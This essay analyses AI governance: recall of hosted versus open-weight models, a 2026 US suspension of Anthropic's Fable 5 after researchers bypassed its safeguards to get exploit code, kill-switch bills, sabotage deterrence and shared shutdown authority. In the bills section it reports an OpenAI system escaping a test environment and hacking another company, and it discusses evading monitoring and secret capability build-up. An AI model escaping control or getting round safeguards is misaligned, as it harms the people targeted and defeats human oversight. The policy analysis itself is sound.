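Defensive acceleration works only if people can tell defensive technology from offensive technology. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that rivals can arm for defence without alarming each other if defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. A vaccine is easy to identify as defensive, but a general-purpose AI model is not, because a model that finds a flaw for a program's owner can find the same flaw for an attacker. Compulsory diffusion of such a model would spread the ability to attack along with the ability to defend.

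### Openly released weights and recall

A developer releases a model openly by publishing its weights for anyone to download. The developer can later take down the download page but cannot delete the copies on other people's machines.

Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a model and a government orders them all to delete it. If each has a 99.9% chance of complying, independently of the others, about ten copies survive on average. The chance that none survives is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%, and one surviving copy is enough to make 10,000 more. Backups at several sites protect data from fire for the same reason, but here the redundancy works against the regulator, as it would against an attacker.

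| Event | Hosted model | Openly released model |
|---|---|---|
| Someone finds a way round its safeguards | The developer can change them for every user | Each user decides whether to update |
| One user abuses it | The developer can close the account | The user keeps the copy |
| A government orders its withdrawal | Service can end the same day | Existing copies keep working |
| The developer goes bankrupt | Service may end | Existing copies keep working |
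| A user wants to remove the safeguards | The user has to trick the system | The user can retrain the weights |

Customers and regulators have reason to prefer opposite results in the last two columns. A hospital that depends on a model wants it to keep working if the supplier shuts down, while an official investigating a dangerous model wants to be able to withdraw it. Open release also lets outside researchers study the weights directly and stops one company from setting the price.

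Some control remains after a model is released, because a very large model needs expensive chips to run. Most users of such a model rent machines from a cloud company, which can refuse to run it for them. Such refusals would reduce large-scale misuse, such as running thousands of copies to attack many targets at once. They would do little about a small model that runs on an office computer, or about a state with its own data centres.

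### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could take a hosted model out of use. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. The order thus had the effect of a general shutdown, though it did not explicitly require one. Bloomberg's *Anthropic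 Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

On 26 June the department cleared Mythos 5 for what its letter called "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the suspension lasted 18 days.

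The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that, in the company's tests, several less capable models found the same flaws and every model could write the same demonstration. The company still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

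These details come mainly from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in playing down the danger. It says the government's letter did not specify the security concern, so outsiders cannot compare the two sides' evidence. But the case shows both the strength and the weakness of central control. One letter to one company was enough to take both models offline within hours, and no customer had a copy to keep using. Anthropic says it had deployed the withdrawn product to hundreds of millions of people. They all lost it because officials objected to some users and the company could not separate those users from the rest.

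The suspension may also have removed very little dangerous ability. Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier Anthropic model, was among the models that could find the flaws described in Amazon's report, and Axios says China was releasing open-weight models that rivalled Opus 4.8. Someone determined to repeat the researchers' work could probably have used one of those. The power to withdraw a model is most valuable before the dangerous ability spreads to models that a government can't reach.

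### Bills that would let government block a model

Anthropic objected to how the government acted but not to the power itself. In its June statement, the company supported government authority to block unsafe deployments through a transparent, fair legal process based on technical facts. Several groups in Washington then tried to draft such a process.

The first bill responded to a loss of control instead of a jailbreak. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that its sponsors introduced it days after an OpenAI system broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) says that developers would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down the most powerful systems. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill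 would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft that would also give AI companies a duty of care but override state AI laws.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three further bills under discussion in early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in force. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes a draft that Anthropic had meanwhile circulated.

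| Proposal | Who checks the model | When government could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency decides which models the rules cover | Homeland Security could order a shutdown in some emergencies, including loss of control |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block release or issue an emergency halt |
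| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A model would need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay | Only for a foreseeable, imminent risk above a set level of harm |

The threshold in Anthropic's draft is more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. On the company's own account of June, the Amazon report would have fallen far short of this test. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than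 it is now. Both points can be true, because a strict test protects a company from unjustified orders and also from justified ones whose grounds officials cannot prove in time.

Supporters of government control want broader powers. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the signatories ask for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits, arguing that voluntary disclosure reveals only what companies allow. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes emergency authority for serious and immediate danger, with due process, but its wording leaves room for dispute about what counts as immediate.

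The SAFE AI Act would go beyond individual models by letting the regulator require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and to maintain human oversight of their research. Emergency halts would be available almost at once, but most other measures would not be available for 18 months. If the record for computing power at one site kept doubling every seven months, it would grow about sixfold in that time.

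The Kill Switch Act would fine a company up to $2 million a day for lacking the means to shut a model down and up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order. For a company with revenue of $36.5 billion a year, or $100 million a day, even the higher fine would cost only a fifth of its daily revenue. It might choose to pay for a week while its lawyers contested the order. None of these powers could retrieve weights that someone had already published, or compel a foreign developer with no business in the United States.

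### Deterrence by sabotage

No regulator can give orders to both the United States and China, so some strategists rely on the threat of attack. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, set out the argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It runs as follows:

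1. A state that built superintelligence first might be able to dominate every other state, or might lose control of the system and endanger them all.
2. Its rivals would therefore have strong reasons to prevent it from succeeding.
3. Large AI projects are vulnerable. Rivals could spy on them, interfere with them covertly, attack them openly through computer networks or, in the last resort, strike their data centres.
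4. Every state knows this, so none makes an all-out attempt.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states are already in this position and should make it more stable. They propose agreeing on the steps of escalation, building data centres away from cities, and allowing some inspection.

Deterrence of this kind requires data centres to stay vulnerable. Let *G* be what a state would gain from a successful project, *L* what it would lose if rivals wrecked it, and *s* the chance that sabotage works. The state has a reason to go ahead if

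(1 − *s*)*G* > *sL*.

If *G* is 100 and *L* is 20, the state breaks even when rivals have about an 83% chance of disabling the project. With a single site that rivals have a 90% chance of disabling, the state has an expected loss of 8, so it holds back. If it buries the site and cuts that chance to 70%, its expected gain is 16. If it instead spreads training over ten sites, and rivals must disable all ten with an independent 90% chance at each, their chance of ending the project falls to 35% and the state's expected gain is 58.

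The example exaggerates the effect of dispersal, because a project with one surviving site out of ten would take about ten times as long, but it gets the direction right. A rival may see preparation for a breakout in a plan that its owner considers defensive, such as the UAE's, which would scatter a campus and put some data centres inside mountains. Even protection against theft has this effect, since guards and isolated networks that keep out thieves also keep out saboteurs. A state cannot easily harden a data centre against terrorists while leaving it open to attack by another great power.

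Critics doubt that rivals would know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that reliable observation is harder than the strategy assumes. Satellites can find a large building but cannot tell a dangerous training run from an ordinary one, and a better training method might need no new building. The buildings are also hard to count from outside, since the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks account for only about half of the world's AI computing, although governments can use spies as well as public records. Spreading training across many sites would make observation even harder.

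A mistaken alarm could also start a war. Suppose a state reviews 50 foreign projects a year and has a 2% chance of wrongly judging each one to be an attempt at superintelligence. It has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm that year. Nuclear deterrence has a clearer trigger, because it threatens retaliation for an attack that has already happened. Sabotage has to come before the event it is meant to prevent, so the state that strikes must rely on its own forecast.

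The 2026 strikes on data centres in the Gulf and Russia confirm that large data centres are easy to hit. But they took place in wars that had already begun, so they are weak evidence of how a nuclear power would react to such a strike in peacetime. Yandex says its supercomputers survived, which suggests that damage to a building may only delay the work inside it.

Supporters of the strategy can answer that rivals will have reasons to sabotage each other whether or not anyone approves, and that clear warnings are safer than improvised ones. This is a good argument for hotlines, inspections and agreed limits, but a weaker one for relying on deterrence, because each side can also respond to the threat by building deeper underground, dispersing further and hurrying to finish before the other strikes. Deterrence is stable only if states accept being vulnerable, and any state that expects to win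 the race has a reason to resist that.

### Whether many powers could coexist

A different argument is that many rival powers will leave one another alone, without a dominant enforcer or a standing threat of sabotage, if restraint serves them better than attack. For that to be true, attacks must fail often enough or attackers must expect enough punishment.

Much of a system's protection against attack comes from the chance of detection. The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell formalized this in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, which considers opponents who will cheat only if they expect not to be caught. If an attack takes 20 steps and the defender has a 10% chance of noticing each one, the attacker has only a 12% chance of finishing unseen. An attacker who gained 10 from success and lost 5 on being caught would expect to gain 1.2 and lose 4.4, so the attack would not be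 worth making. Large operations are often easier to detect than small ones because they have more steps and more people who might talk.

This kind of balance already exists among banks, companies and most neighbouring countries, which deal with one another every day although each could do the others some damage. Defensive acceleration would try to extend it to AI by making attacks less likely to succeed, while audits of computing and shared incident records would make attackers easier to identify.

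The reply is that superintelligence would remove the conditions the balance depends on. Punishment deters an attacker only if it expects someone to survive and respond. Monitoring works only if others can observe the attacker's resources. A superintelligent system might invent a weapon nobody had prepared for, build up its strength in secret, and need no human accomplices who could leak the plan. In the example above, removing the loss of 5 would make the attack worth attempting even with a 12% chance of success.

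Faster growth in computing power strengthens this reply. If two rivals' computing power doubles every seven months, a one-year lead gives the leader 3.3 times as much as the follower. If it doubled every month, the leader would have about 4,000 times as much. A balance between near-equals could therefore disappear within a year without either side planning an attack.

Nobody has tested these claims on a superintelligent system, and the reply assumes that one such system would pull far ahead before others noticed or caught up. If several advanced together, they might restrain one another. The argument for coexistence is therefore reasonable for AI systems that people direct and whose abilities remain comparable, but it cannot by itself justify giving up control over systems that may eventually meet neither condition. Buterin himself wants power dispersed, yet he has also proposed a way to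 pause most of the world's AI hardware.

### Resilient services with accountable operators

Several proposals try to protect useful services from attack while keeping a way to stop dangerous models. The simplest is to keep the service running without protecting any particular model. When a filter blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic sends the request to the older Opus 4.8. A regulator could require a similar fallback for when a whole model is withdrawn, with users moved to an earlier version that had already passed its tests. Hospitals and payment companies would get somewhat worse results but keep working.

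A fallback would have reduced the harm in June 2026, when Anthropic's other models stayed available but customers who had built products around Fable 5 had to adapt them without notice. It would need advance testing and enough chips to run.

Each site would also need a legally accountable operator. The operator could keep copies of a model in several places if it recorded them all and regularly rehearsed stopping them. These requirements would be harder to meet for a network of volunteers who each held part of a model, because no one participant could stop the rest. The network could name an organisation before training began to answer for it, but that organisation would then become a target for attackers and political pressure.

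Liability can encourage both aims. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that Buterin wants AI users, service providers and developers to be legally liable for harm. He has also suggested that the owners of any equipment an AI hijacks share the liability. That would give owners a reason to secure their machines, but a small clinic might have to pay for an attack it could not realistically have prevented.

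### Shared authority over shutdown

If one official can stop a model, an attacker has to deceive or corrupt only that person, but requiring many officials to agree may leave a dangerous model running while they try to reach one another. Suppose five bodies hold shutdown keys. Each has a 5% chance of falling under the control of someone who wants a wrongful shutdown and a 10% chance of being unreachable in a real emergency, and all these chances are independent.

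| Rule for a shutdown | Chance that a wrongful one is possible | Chance that a necessary one is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One body alone holds the power | 5% | 10% |
| Any one of five | 23% | 0.001% |
| Any three of five | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring three of the five holders is much better in both respects than relying on one body. As with spare cables, the advantage depends on their independence. Five agencies that answer to the same president would give little protection against an abusive order, so the holders might include a court, a technical regulator and bodies in other countries. In urgent cases, one official could order a pause that would lapse after a few days unless two others confirmed it. The company could then contest the evidence before a longer suspension, which would address part of Anthropic's complaint about June.

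Buterin's pause applies the same idea to hardware. Industrial AI chips would keep running only if three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all signed an approval every week. The chips could only be approved all together, so no government could switch off its rivals' chips and exempt its own. Buterin would use the mechanism to cut the world's available computing by 90% to 99% for a year or two if humanity needed more time to prepare.

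This would be a strong safeguard against runaway AI, but it would also create a shared weakness for every AI service in the world. If an outage or dispute kept each body from signing in one week out of a hundred, the chance of at least one worldwide stoppage in a year would be 79%. A grace period of a few weeks would prevent most accidental stoppages, but would also let a dangerous system run for longer. Exempting consumer devices, as Buterin proposes, would at least keep small local models working.

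### Limits on which models spread

The most direct way to remain able to recall AI models is to decide which ones people may copy freely. A developer could first offer a new model only as a hosted service, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights later if the risks proved small. Testers would need to examine the model with its safeguards removed, because someone will remove them after release. Models that failed these tests would stay with operators who could withdraw them, while ordinary translation, teaching and transcription models could spread as widely as the internet's software.

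Such limits also slow the spread of defensive tools, so governments would need to give hospitals, water companies and open-source maintainers supervised access to the restricted models. They would also have to revise the limits often, because restricting a model when a freely available one has the same abilities provides little protection and gives the restricted model's owner a commercial advantage.

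A single country can apply these limits only to its own developers. If companies elsewhere publish equally capable weights a few months later, the limits delay the spread of the ability by only those months. Defenders can use that time to repair flaws and strengthen their systems. A longer delay would require the main AI powers to agree on which models to keep under control, accept the same restrictions on their own companies, and set up inspections that each could trust.
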